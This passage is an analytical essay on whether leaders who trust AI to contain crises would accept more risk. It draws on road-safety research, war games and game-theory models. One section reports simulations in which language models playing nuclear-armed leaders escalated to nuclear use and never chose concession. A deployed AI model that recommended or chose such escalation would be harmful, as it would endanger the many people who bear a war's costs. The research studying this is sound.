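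According to CSIS, the informed players expected the rival's systems to notice weak signals, so they thought small moves would be enough. Confidence in an AI system made these players choose milder moves, which is the opposite of risk compensation. But the result is fragile because the players in each group discussed the crisis together, and one persuasive speaker could have changed many of their choices. The 29 players therefore provide much less evidence than 29 people deciding separately would.

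CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The game can't support that conclusion because the rival had AI in both versions. CSIS recognises that a future game should include a rival without AI. That game would also have to vary the players' own AI to measure how feeling protected by it affects leaders.

### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have replaced the human players with AI. In a Hoover Institution interview, Schneider lists human players among the defining features of a war game, so most of these exercises are better described as simulations.

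*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a Taiwan crisis game in which people ran one American security council and AI ran another. The human council was more aggressive early on. It sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that an attack on an American satellite was an act of war, but chose not to use force to defend two small island groups. The AI council was more cautious. China backed down in the game with the human council but invaded Taiwan in the game with the AI council.

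The difference between two playthroughs may be luck, but it shows why researchers should record the outcome of a crisis as well as the boldness of each move. An adviser that makes a leader more cautious could still make war more likely if the rival sees caution as weakness. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a later exercise by the National Security Institute, had AI play the enemy, so it doesn't test reliance on AI either.

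*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed simulation. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and informed only the side whose action it had changed.

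| Model | Reached use of tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident, though it had already chosen very violent actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game. No model used any of the eight options that involved giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

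Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

These figures are alarming, but they don't show that AI made anyone accept more risk. Every leader in every game was a language model, and no people played the same scenarios for comparison. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, because every game had a winner and a model playing to win had little reason to concede. The briefing described one side's leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the wild behaviour may have come from a model playing the role it was given.

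In one game, GPT-5.2 produced something like a belief that the war could be contained. Near a deadline, it chose a broad nuclear campaign, described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", and predicted that they would not immediately lead to attacks on either homeland. The accident rule then turned the campaign into all-out war. A human leader could make the same misjudgement. But the model was also facing defeat, which might have led it to strike even if it had predicted a wider war.

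Payne suggests that Claude took more risk because it was confident in its own analysis. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the danger of escalation, then escalated sharply anyway. But the explanation a model gives may not be what produced its choice, and Payne didn't vary how confident the models were.

Other simulations have produced less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two AI-run nuclear states with a long-standing border dispute into a crisis. Payne's results and an earlier study had led them to expect escalation, but the two sides avoided war, and the researchers had to raise the stakes to see what would provoke a war. Keating mentions researchers who got less escalatory advice by changing a model's instructions. The violence in a simulation may therefore depend as much on its design as on the model.

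### What a model can reveal about a human leader

Simulations like Payne's can show what advice a leader might receive. If a model tends to recommend nuclear threats when a deadline is near, a government should know that before consulting it in a crisis. But following reckless advice is not risk compensation. Risk compensation could occur with an adviser that always recommends restraint, if its calm and thorough analysis persuades the leader that the confrontation is under control.

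A researcher could instead cheaply have a language model play the human leader and tell it that an AI system will contain the crisis, but Lamparth and colleagues give good reasons to distrust its answers. They had three models simulate the human teams in the Hoover game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

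That is a serious flaw here, because protection seems to embolden some governments and not others. The models also responded to the experiment differently from people. The crew's level of training affected GPT-3.5's choices but not the human teams'. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may imitate people better. To test whether they do on this question, researchers would need results from people randomly assigned different beliefs about containment.

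*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions, including risk compensation, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies used random assignment to test whether people escalate further when told that an AI system will keep a confrontation contained than when told it will not. A limited search found no experiment that did, although one may exist.

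A simulation to test for risk compensation would not be hard to design. Every player would face the same crisis with the same AI system. Half would be told that the system had stopped 9 out of 10 clashes from spreading in trials, and the other half that it had stopped 5 out of 10. The organisers would ask each player how likely a wider war was, to check that the information had changed their beliefs, and then record the player's decisions. If the players who were told 9 out of 10 ordered more blockades and strikes, that would be good evidence of risk compensation. A third group with no system would show whether simply having one changes what players do.

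The game should also begin before the crisis. Most of the games described here put players into a confrontation that is already under way, so researchers can measure how sharply players act but not whether they would have entered the confrontation. Players could choose between negotiating over a disputed island, which would mean giving something up, and sending a fleet. If the claim about leaders is right, more of the players with the trusted system will send the fleet.

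The organisers decide how well the imaginary system works, so they could separate how effective players believe it is from how effective it actually is, which is almost impossible with real governments. They could give some players a system that works as well as promised and others one that works much less well, then calculate the offset from the number of wars in each group.

The main difficulty is finding enough players. Suppose that 40 per cent of people would order a blockade with the less trusted system and 50 per cent with the more trusted one. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, each deciding separately. A game for experts can't easily reach that number, but a survey with a written scenario can. Kahn and colleagues drew their public sample from a survey of 9,000 adults. *The Prompt War* (2025) used a similar format to study how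 a language model decides on military intervention. It varied details such as domestic support and international condemnation, and ran each version 100 times. The same method would work with human respondents if the scenario included a sentence about containment. Experts could then play a smaller game, though it would show only whether they responded much more strongly than the public did.

People may be bolder in a survey than in office because nobody dies if they are wrong. A vivid game might reduce this problem, but it could also change the belief the researchers want to study. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American war game from 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Someone who has just played through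 an ending like that may not believe any promise about containment, so each person should play only once.

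## When people compensate, and whether leaders meet those conditions

No one has yet run a direct experiment on belief in containment, so the best guide to how leaders might behave is when other people compensate. Taxi drivers in Munich took more risks once they had anti-lock brakes, but drivers in Newfoundland don't seem to have done so once they wore seat belts. Several reviewers have tried to explain such differences by listing the conditions that make compensation likely.

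### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund's published lecture, *Risky business* (2000), gives the most useful list of conditions. As Vrolix summarises it, people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so.

Most drivers don't notice the steel beams inside their car doors, so they don't compensate for them. A driver can also know about a device but feel no safer because of it. Hedlund counts any effect on the person, including the discomfort of a helmet, but risk compensation requires the person to feel safer. People also need a motive to compensate. A taxi driver who finishes a trip sooner can pick up another fare, while someone out for a Sunday drive may gain nothing from speed. They also need the freedom to change their behavior. Police enforce most traffic laws loosely, so drivers can usually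 choose how fast to go. A train driver whose speed is limited by a computer can't respond to better brakes by going faster.

Hedlund worded his rules of thumb as reasons not to expect compensation. For instance, drivers won't compensate if they have no motive to change. The rules don't imply that drivers will compensate whenever all four conditions hold, and they can't be used to calculate how much drivers will compensate.

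Elvik, whose work Vrolix also reviews, published a longer list of conditions in 2004. He expected more compensation when people had already adjusted to a danger. For example, drivers who slow down on a narrow road can speed up again if it is widened. He also expected more compensation when a measure has a large effect, and less when an accident would do a lot of damage.

According to Elvik's list, people should also compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that make accidents less harmful. Lund and O'Neill had suggested in 1986 that the reason is feedback, because a driver feels better brakes at every stop but feels an airbag only in a crash. Consistent with this, Sagberg's team in Oslo found more compensation for anti-lock brakes than for airbags. Stock-car racing is a possible counterexample, because accidents rose after NASCAR required a head-and-neck restraint,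 which does nothing until a crash. Perhaps a strong enough motive makes up for the lack of feedback.

### How large the offset usually is

One critical review of the theory and evidence on risk compensation concluded that support for significant offsetting is weak. According to the review, the theory makes too little allowance for how badly people perceive risk and how long they take to learn about a new rule. The review's other criticisms were that researchers lump together different kinds of regulation and driving, and that their results are mixed.

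The objections about perception and learning are similar to Hedlund's conditions. A driver who hasn't learned what a device does is unlikely to feel safer because of it. The sceptics and Hedlund could therefore agree about when people compensate but disagree about how often it happens.

A common summary of the research is that people compensate in many settings but usually give up less than half of the direct benefit. Most results for whole populations fit that summary, including Crandall and Graham's estimate. Even if compensation explained the entire shortfall after American seat belt laws, which is unlikely, the offset would be little more than half.

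The summary fits some smaller groups badly. In Evans and Herman's experiment at a road junction, drivers used up about three quarters of their added safety margin, and the Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer crashes than those without them. An average over millions of drivers is more reassuring about a national law than about the world's 200 or so heads of government, because a few of those leaders could account for most of the dangerous confrontations.

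### Masks and cruise control

Mask orders during the Covid-19 pandemic show how people respond when all four of Hedlund's conditions plausibly hold. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from smart devices to compare Americans' movements before and after their state or county ordered them to wear masks. The orders took effect on different dates, so the researchers could treat them as a natural experiment. People under an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went out more to some businesses, especially restaurants. Yan and colleagues couldn't tell whether this led to more infections overall or fewer.

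A mask order may also coincide with other reasons to go out, such as businesses reopening, although the researchers used several statistical controls. If the result is right, mask orders led people to compensate even though seat belt laws mostly didn't. One possible reason is that a mask order also covers everyone else in the shop, so even someone who doubts that their own mask does much may feel safer, while a driver isn't reassured in this way by other people's seat belts.

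In *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh think that people compensate less for precautions they have chosen, and that an order can also provoke people into asserting their freedom. That would be a reason to expect leaders to compensate less, since a head of government usually chooses whether to rely on AI. But people choose protection for different reasons. A leader who buys an AI system to avoid wars resembles someone who wears a mask out of caution, while one who buys it to gain an advantage over a rival is more like a racing driver.

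Adaptive cruise control is closer to an AI system, because it automatically adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Vrolix describes a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis in which people drove faster with the system and left smaller minimum gaps. Stanton and colleagues found no difference in speed or distance, but when the system failed, 4 of their 12 drivers hit the car in front. On a test track, Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers to press the brake when the car ahead showed its brake lights. With the system on, the drivers pressed the brake within a safe time about a third less often.

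Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis's drivers seem to have compensated. Stanton's drivers look complacent instead, because they didn't choose to take more risk but weren't ready to take over. People don't need a motive to become complacent, so a leader who has nothing to gain from risk could still get into trouble by trusting an AI system, though this wouldn't be risk compensation.

### Comparing the results

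The table compares some of the main results with Hedlund's conditions. The British figures come from Harvey and Durbin. According to Vrolix, they warned that other changes might explain the rise in deaths among people outside cars.

| Device and setting | Kind of study | Result | Conditions in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts, Newfoundland law | Roadside observation, with a comparison province | No sign of riskier driving | Feeling safer, motive |
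| Seat belts, British law | Casualty statistics | Drivers' casualties down 23%; deaths up 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists | Feeling safer, motive |
| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Random assignment | Faster driving, sharper bends, no fewer crashes | None |
| Anti-lock brakes, Ohio motorways | Speeds measured from bridges | No clear rise in speed | Noticing |
| Adaptive cruise control | Simulators and test track | Mixed results for speed; slower reactions | Freedom |
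| Bicycle helmets, new users | Riding experiments | No rise in speed | Feeling safer |
| Ropes and guardrails, virtual roof | Experiment | Risk-taking up by as much as 55% | None |
| Head-and-neck restraints, stock cars | Before and after a rule | More accidents, far fewer serious injuries | None |
| Mask orders, United States | Natural experiment | 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home | None |

People compensated in every case where no condition is in doubt. Where one is in doubt, the results are mostly negative or mixed, with the British law the clearest exception. This pattern fits Hedlund's four conditions, but the judgements in the last column were made with the results already known. Drivers in Newfoundland would have noticed their seat belts, and many surely wanted to get home sooner. If they had speeded up, it would have been easy to decide that they met all four conditions. In a fairer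 test, researchers would ask people how safe they felt and what they stood to gain before measuring how they behaved.

### The argument about leaders

The claim about leaders can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders know that they have an AI system for managing crises.
2. They believe that it will keep confrontations contained.
3. They want something that taking risks could get them.
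4. They are able to act on that wish.
5. Therefore, they will accept more risk.

The premises match Hedlund's conditions, which are necessary for compensation but don't guarantee it. Peltzman's model gives a reason to expect it, because someone who weighs gains against expected losses will take more risk when the expected losses fall. It's plausible that leaders would do the same, but we can't tell from this whether the extra risk would be large or trivial.

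### Whether leaders know about the systems

Any head of government who follows the news knows that armed forces use AI. According to Schneider, the United States uses the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, to monitor satellites, assign tasks to drones and support commanders' decisions. A leader could know about such systems without thinking of them as protection against a wider war.

Leaders notice some AI systems much more easily than others. A leader who consults an AI adviser every morning is well aware of it. A program that sorts satellite images in an intelligence agency is easier to overlook, like the beams inside a car door. It may make the country safer, but it is unlikely to change what the leader does.

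An AI system that a leader doesn't know about could still affect the leader's decisions through the staff who use it. Suppose staff believe an AI forecast that a blockade has a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. They tell the president that war is very unlikely, without mentioning the AI, and the president orders the blockade. This isn't risk compensation, because the forecast hasn't protected anyone. The president has just come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the blockade is less dangerous than it seemed. An investigator who found that governments with AI ordered more blockades would have to separate this effect from that of leaders believing AI would help them contain a crisis.

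### Whether leaders believe AI can contain a crisis

Some scholars think AI could help to calm a crisis. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue in a policy brief that it could help leaders to recognise that an opponent may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. The AI would search past and current data for patterns that human analysts had missed. The brief appears in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection from a research project funded by the Australian Department of Defence. Wheeler and Holmes support the idea with thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, which illustrate how AI might have helped but aren't evidence that it would have.

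If AI worked this way, it could make leaders more cautious. A president who learns that a naval exercise has frightened the other side has a reason to call it off. But the president might instead decide that one more exercise can do little harm, because the AI would show how the other side was reacting. Wheeler and Holmes themselves warn against relying too heavily on AI, because trust between leaders often depends on meeting face to face. Other contributors to the collection are more worried. Luba Zatsepina thinks that relying too much on AI in nuclear decisions could lead to miscalculation or unintended escalation.

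Schneider expects people to overrate AI, as the players in her hacking game overrated a cyber weapon. She points to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a subject overestimate their own ability. New leaders without military experience may accept an AI system's optimistic assessment because they don't know enough to question it. She adds that developers design many AI agents to inspire confidence, and that users may not see how uncertain the agents' advice is.

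However, much of the overconfidence Schneider describes is about winning. A leader who expects an easy victory overestimates what an attack will gain, while one who believes the crisis can be contained expects a failed attack to do less harm. Both might attack, and a war game that recorded only their moves wouldn't show which belief was behind the decision.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) comes closer to the claim itself. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also distinguishes how effective a technology is from how effective people believe it is. He expects many military uses of AI to go through three stages. People first overrate the technology, then trust it too little after accidents and disappointments, and finally learn from experience what it can do. In the first stage, he warns, militaries might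 believe that AI gives them an advantage in surveillance and become "more likely to take chances in crisis situations".

Horowitz also gives reasons to expect caution. An AI system for detecting missile launches would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. An enemy might also hack or deceive it. Knowing this, governments may be more careful about where they use AI. But a government that is careful about using AI can still be reckless about entering confrontations. It might keep AI out of its nuclear warning system, yet send a fleet into disputed waters because it trusts AI to control the fleet's drones. Horowitz accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell which effect will be stronger.

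His hope that experience will correct mistaken beliefs may be too optimistic in the case of containment. In the earlier invented example, 4 in 100 confrontations grow into a war without AI, and 2 in 100 do with a system that works. A government with a useless system would still have a 66 per cent chance of getting through ten confrontations without a war, compared with 82 per cent for a government with a working one. Ten confrontations without a war are therefore weak evidence that the system works, but a leader could easily treat them as proof.

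Statements by heads of government would be better evidence of what they believe. Horowitz cites several official positions, all from before 2025. France, China, Britain and the United States have each said that they won't integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control those weapons. These positions don't show whether leaders believe AI will keep a confrontation contained, since a leader could trust AI to limit a clash at sea but not to launch a missile. Public statements are also an imperfect guide, because a leader might claim to trust AI in order to look unafraid.

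### What leaders want and what they can do

Leaders often want things that a confrontation might win, such as territory or a rival's concessions. Research on alliances suggests that protection emboldens dissatisfied governments more than satisfied ones, and Elvik's point about earlier adjustment may help explain why. A government that has wanted a disputed island for decades but held back for fear of a wider war is like a driver who has slowed down on a narrow road. A trusted AI system would seem to make that war less likely, so the government might press its claim, just as the driver might speed up if the road were widened. A government that never wanted the island would have no reason to change course.

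Schneider's hacking game suggests a motive that doesn't depend on ambition. Her players could see no clear way to calm the crisis or defeat the enemy, so they seized on the new weapon as a way out. A leader content with the status quo might do the same if a crisis was going badly. This would make confrontations more intense without making them more common.

A war could destroy a city, which is far more damage than a typical car accident does. If Elvik is right that people compensate less when an accident would do more damage, leaders may avoid taking extra risks even when they think the remaining chance of war is small.

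Leaders also differ in how freely they can act, and AI could change that freedom, which a seat belt doesn't do for a driver. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or turn their weapons on the regime. With AI-enabled forces, a few loyal people could do the work of many. Schneider suggests that an autocrat might replace doubtful subordinates with obedient AI agents. Both arguments rest on theories about autocracy. Horowitz adds that autocrats might be wary of AI at first because they dislike delegating power.

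Officers who use their own judgement can restrain a government. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of an American nuclear attack, correctly decided that it was a malfunction and reported it as one. If AI took over work like his, fewer people would be able to stop a mistake.

More leaders may meet all four conditions than we would expect if the conditions were unrelated. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of leaders know about a system for managing crises, 50 per cent believe in it, 50 per cent want something they could get by taking risks, and 60 per cent are free to act. If these traits are unrelated, 12 per cent of leaders have all four. But if wishful thinking of the kind Schneider describes means that the leaders who want to take risks are also the ones who believe in the system, the figure doubles to 24 per cent, and these would be the leaders other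 countries have most reason to fear.

### How much the systems would have to prevent

If governments enter twice as many confrontations because they believe they can contain them, AI has to halve the chance that each one grows into a wider war to keep the expected number of wider wars the same. The required reduction is smaller if governments enter fewer extra confrontations, and larger if they also act more aggressively in each one. The last column of the table assumes that more aggressive behaviour makes each confrontation 50 per cent more dangerous, before counting any reduction from AI.

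| Rise in the number of confrontations | Reduction needed if each is as dangerous as before | Reduction needed if each is 50% more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 39% |
| 25% | 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% |

Doubling is a severe assumption. Even the largest increase in the roofing experiment was 55 per cent, and those workers knew they couldn't fall far. The table also shows that a modest rise in the number of confrontations could matter less than a change in how leaders conduct them. If confrontations become 10 per cent more common but no more dangerous, a fairly weak system is enough to break even. If they also become 50 per cent more dangerous, the system has to prevent about two fifths of the wars that would otherwise follow to break even.

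The threshold also depends on who has the systems. Suppose a quarter of all confrontations involve leaders who believe in containment, and these leaders double their number of confrontations, so the total rises by 25 per cent. If AI makes every confrontation safer, including those of leaders who don't trust it, it needs to cut the danger of each by only 20 per cent to offset the increase. If only the believers have AI, it still has to cut the danger of their confrontations by half.

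These figures count wars and leave out the harm from confrontations that stay small. The Kargil War was contained, but it killed more than 1,000 people. If leaders fight more limited wars because they trust AI to keep them limited, the systems will have contributed to the extra deaths even if no wider war follows. The true threshold is therefore somewhat higher than the one in the table.

Nobody knows whether real systems could reach it. Horowitz finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect stability between nuclear powers. He does expect unpredictable errors to become more likely in situations that a system's training data doesn't cover well. A system that usually limits a conflict could also do great harm when it fails. Ashley Deeks, a law professor writing in Erskine's collection, suggests that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.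 If so, counting mistakes would understate the danger, because an AI's mistake could provoke a stronger response than a person's.

Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults, as with any overrated device. When people trust a good system too little, they have no reason to take extra risks, but they may also ignore it, and an AI adviser can't prevent a war if leaders ignore its advice. By contrast, a control system that keeps drones inside an agreed area might provide nearly all of its direct benefit even if the leader has little faith in it.

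## Where state leaders differ from drivers

Unlike a bend in the road, a rival government can see what a leader is doing and respond. The break-even figures don't account for this, because they are calculated as if the danger of a confrontation depended only on how one leader handles it and how well the AI works. Heads of government also differ from drivers in how they learn, who helps them decide and who suffers if they are wrong. Some of these differences make risk compensation less likely among leaders, while others make it more dangerous if it happens.

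### A rival who reacts

A rival can deliberately exploit a leader's confidence in AI, whereas an icy road is equally slippery whether or not the driver trusts the brakes. Motorists may leave less room for a cyclist in a helmet, but they gain nothing by hitting him. A rival that learns a leader relies on AI to follow its ships can send decoys to fool the system or press harder in an area the system doesn't cover. CSET considers attacks on AI systems dangerous enough that it wants the United States to commit to restraint where such attacks might cause escalation.

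A leader who expects a rival to respond in this way has a reason for caution that a driver lacks. The danger is greater if the leader doesn't expect it. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, writes that leaders tend to overestimate both their own control over events and how centralised and disciplined their opponents are. A leader who thinks this way could mistake a local commander's blunder for a deliberate attack, or trust an AI forecast that assumes the rival government controls all its forces.

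But a rival can also make a confrontation safer. Unlike a road, a government that wants to avoid war can give in. The bolder leader then wins a concession without a fight, as states under a nuclear umbrella seem to have done. Risk compensation becomes more harmful if the rival resists or sets a trap.

### Creating danger on purpose

Most drivers would welcome less danger on the same trip, but a leader in a crisis may want more danger for a while because it puts pressure on the other side.

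Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, explained that a government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war with an enemy that would destroy it in return. But it can take steps that make an unintended war more likely, and leave the enemy to decide whether the dispute is worth the risk. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and strategists call the practice brinkmanship.

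*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) retells Thomas Schelling's analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall, but one can dance around on the loose gravel until the other gives in. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes a similar scene, in which a gust of wind could kill both people although neither chose to fall.

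Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 worked partly in this way, by raising the risk that someone would start shooting. During the crisis, an American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission. Khrushchev proved less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk. A numerical model by Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) suggests that the crisis came very close to disaster.

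If a threat always worked, nobody would ever have to carry it out, so a leader could threaten something as terrible as he liked. The risk of error forces him to threaten less. A leader who believes AI has nearly eliminated errors would have less reason to hold back, which would be a clear case of risk compensation.

Wilde's thermostat also fits brinkmanship better than it fits driving, because a leader who wants to frighten a rival needs the risk to reach a certain level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival will yield once it thinks the chance of war has reached 2 per cent, and that each naval manoeuvre adds about 1 percentage point. The leader needs two manoeuvres, or four if both sides believe that AI has halved the danger of each one. After four manoeuvres, the total risk is back at 2 per cent if the AI works, and about 4 per cent if it makes no difference. A driver has no comparable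 reason to use up all the safety that better brakes provide.

Leaders might instead decide that brinkmanship had become too much trouble. Four manoeuvres take more resources than two and give the rival longer to prepare, so sanctions or talks might look better. Which response is more common would depend on leaders' other options, and this model is too simple to determine which.

Powell challenged Schelling's account by arguing that if leaders are rational and control their own forces, neither side will choose nuclear war. A limited action will then stay limited, and only accidents or irrational behaviour leave anything to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that plenty of chance remains, because leaders have to choose how to respond to accidents, may lose their tempers after a humiliation, and can't fully control what other people do. AI might prevent some of the accidents, but it would do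 much less to stop a president from acting in anger. A leader who trusts AI to contain a crisis could therefore underestimate the danger even if the AI works as expected.

A government could also use automation to make a crisis harder to stop. Johnson discusses machines that would retaliate without a human decision, such as the Soviet-era Perimetr system, which now uses AI, according to some media reports. In theory, an enemy would have no reason to test its opponent's resolve, because no human would be deciding whether to retaliate. Johnson also suggests that stepping back from a danger created by a machine might hurt a leader's reputation less than losing a contest of wills. But the same machine could start a war after a false alarm, and Johnson reports that nuclear powers agree this risk outweighs the possible benefits.

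### When both sides believe in containment

A simple game shows how a system could make disaster more likely even if it works as well as both sides believe. Two leaders each choose whether to press a dispute or yield. If one presses and the other yields, the one who presses gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 5. If both press, each expects 5 − 1,000q, where q is the chance that their clash turns into a disaster that lowers each leader's payoff by 1,000.

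Suppose neither leader knows what the other will do. If the rival presses with probability p, yielding is worth 5(1 − p) on average, while pressing is worth 10(1 − p) + p(5 − 1000q). The two are equal when

p = 5/(1000q)

If both leaders press with this probability, neither can do better by changing, a situation game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. When q is 10 per cent, each leader presses 5 per cent of the time. Both press in 1 of every 400 disputes, and a tenth of those clashes end in disaster, so 1 dispute in 4,000 ends in disaster.

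Now an AI system halves q to 5 per cent, and both leaders know it. Each presses 10 per cent of the time, so both press in 1 of every 100 disputes. One clash in 20 ends in disaster, so the overall chance that a dispute ends in disaster doubles to 1 in 2,000. Unlike Peltzman's driver, who would have gained some time, the leaders are also worse off by their own reckoning, since the average value of a dispute to each of them falls from 4.75 to 4.50.

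The table gives the overall chance of disaster under different beliefs. "Works" means that the system really does halve q.

| Who believes the system works | Leader A presses | Leader B presses | Disaster if it works | Disaster if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only A, and both leaders know this | 5% | 10% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
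| Only A, and B doesn't know | 100% | 5% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |

As the system improves and q falls, both leaders press more often, and the overall chance of disaster keeps rising until q reaches 0.5 per cent. At that point both always press, and one dispute in 200 ends in disaster. The chance of disaster drops only as q falls further. To bring it back to 1 in 4,000, the system would have to cut q from 10 per cent to 0.025 per cent, preventing 99.75 per cent of the disasters that clashes would otherwise cause.

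These results assume the mixed equilibrium, but the game has two others. In each, one leader always presses and the other always yields, so there are no disasters and halving q makes no difference. Rivals with a long history may well settle into such a pattern. If A trusts a secret system and presses every time, B will eventually notice and start yielding. The last row of the table therefore describes a dangerous period before B works out what has changed.

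In the third row, only A believes in the system and both leaders know this. A presses no more often than before, but B presses twice as often. This happens because in a mixed equilibrium each leader's behaviour has to keep the other indifferent between pressing and not pressing, so B must press more to offset A's new confidence. The result is the opposite of what the claim about leaders predicts, and it's hard to imagine a real government reasoning this way, so we shouldn't take the model literally. The game does show that when two sides both believe in containment, we can't estimate the danger by adding up how each would respond alone.

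### Few crises to learn from

Someone who commutes by car five days a week makes about 500 trips a year, while a head of government may face only a few serious crises in a career. Leaders are therefore probably less likely to compensate at first, because they may never have seen an AI system stop a clash from spreading, whereas drivers notice improved brakes every time they stop.

Once a leader does trust the system, however, experience will do little to correct a mistake. In the earlier example, a working system halves the chance of war in each confrontation from 4 to 2 per cent. There would have to be about 110 confrontations in a row without a war, more than any leader will see, before that record was ten times as likely with a working system as with a useless one.

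Governments may find it hard to learn from one another's crises. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that past wars are similar enough for an AI system to find useful patterns in them. He notes that success for Ukraine might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or simply surviving as an independent country. Renic is discussing how to judge whether a war will succeed. Escalation should be a little easier to judge, because we can usually tell whether a conflict has spread. Even so, naval standoffs differ from one another far more than wet bends in a road do.

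Frequent feedback doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Renic notes that American leaders in Vietnam relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant and treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress. An AI system used in crises might correctly forecast a rival's ship movements every day for years. A leader could then easily come to trust its forecast of how the rival would respond to an attack, even though nobody has been able to check that kind of forecast.

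CSET recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. But in the Canadian brake experiment, people who had practised emergency stops with ABS were the ones who drove faster. A leader who only watches successful demonstrations may also become bolder, so the tests should include cases in which the system fails.

### Advisers, generals and legislatures

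A driver can speed up without asking anyone, but a leader who wants a blockade needs officers to plan it and usually some support from ministers. A legislature may also refuse to pay for it. Any of these people could point out that the leader has overrated an AI system, so group decisions should often make risk compensation less likely.

Several advisers are more likely than one to catch a mistake only if they judge for themselves. Suppose a leader has five advisers, each with a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a forecast is too optimistic. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 83 per cent. If all five rely on the same AI analysis, and would either all notice its flaw or all miss it, the chance is still 30 per cent. The extra advisers would then make the leader more confident without improving the decision.

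Johnson accepts that AI could make advisers less prone to groupthink, but he expects it to speed up crises too, leaving less time to discuss alternatives. He also warns that a group's hostility to an outside enemy can lead decision-makers to overlook or reject other options. Renic wants governments to keep some slack in the process so that people can weigh political, legal and moral questions, even though this is inefficient. The slack would help with overconfidence in general, provided the rival allows time for it.

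A leader's subordinates can also compensate. An AI system that helps ships avoid dangerous encounters might not change a president's behavior, but a captain who trusts it might sail closer to the rival's fleet. Local decisions can change a crisis, as when Soviet forces shot down a plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Anyone who watches only heads of government could therefore miss much of the extra risk. Making decisions in groups could increase or reduce compensation, probably depending more on whether people feel able to disagree than on how many people are involved.

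### Harm to other people

A reckless driver may kill a pedestrian, but is also likely to be hurt in a serious crash. Most of the people who die in a war had no part in the decision to risk it. This difference could make leaders compensate less than drivers, although we might expect the opposite. A leader who doesn't care about a war's victims was never restrained by concern for them, so making war less likely removes little restraint.

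Whatever the leader's motives, other people bear nearly all of the extra risk a leader takes. The AI may protect some of them, such as the leader's own citizens, but not people in countries where rival powers fight through local allies. Leaders can lose office after a failed war and could die in a nuclear one, but their own losses aren't in proportion to the harm.

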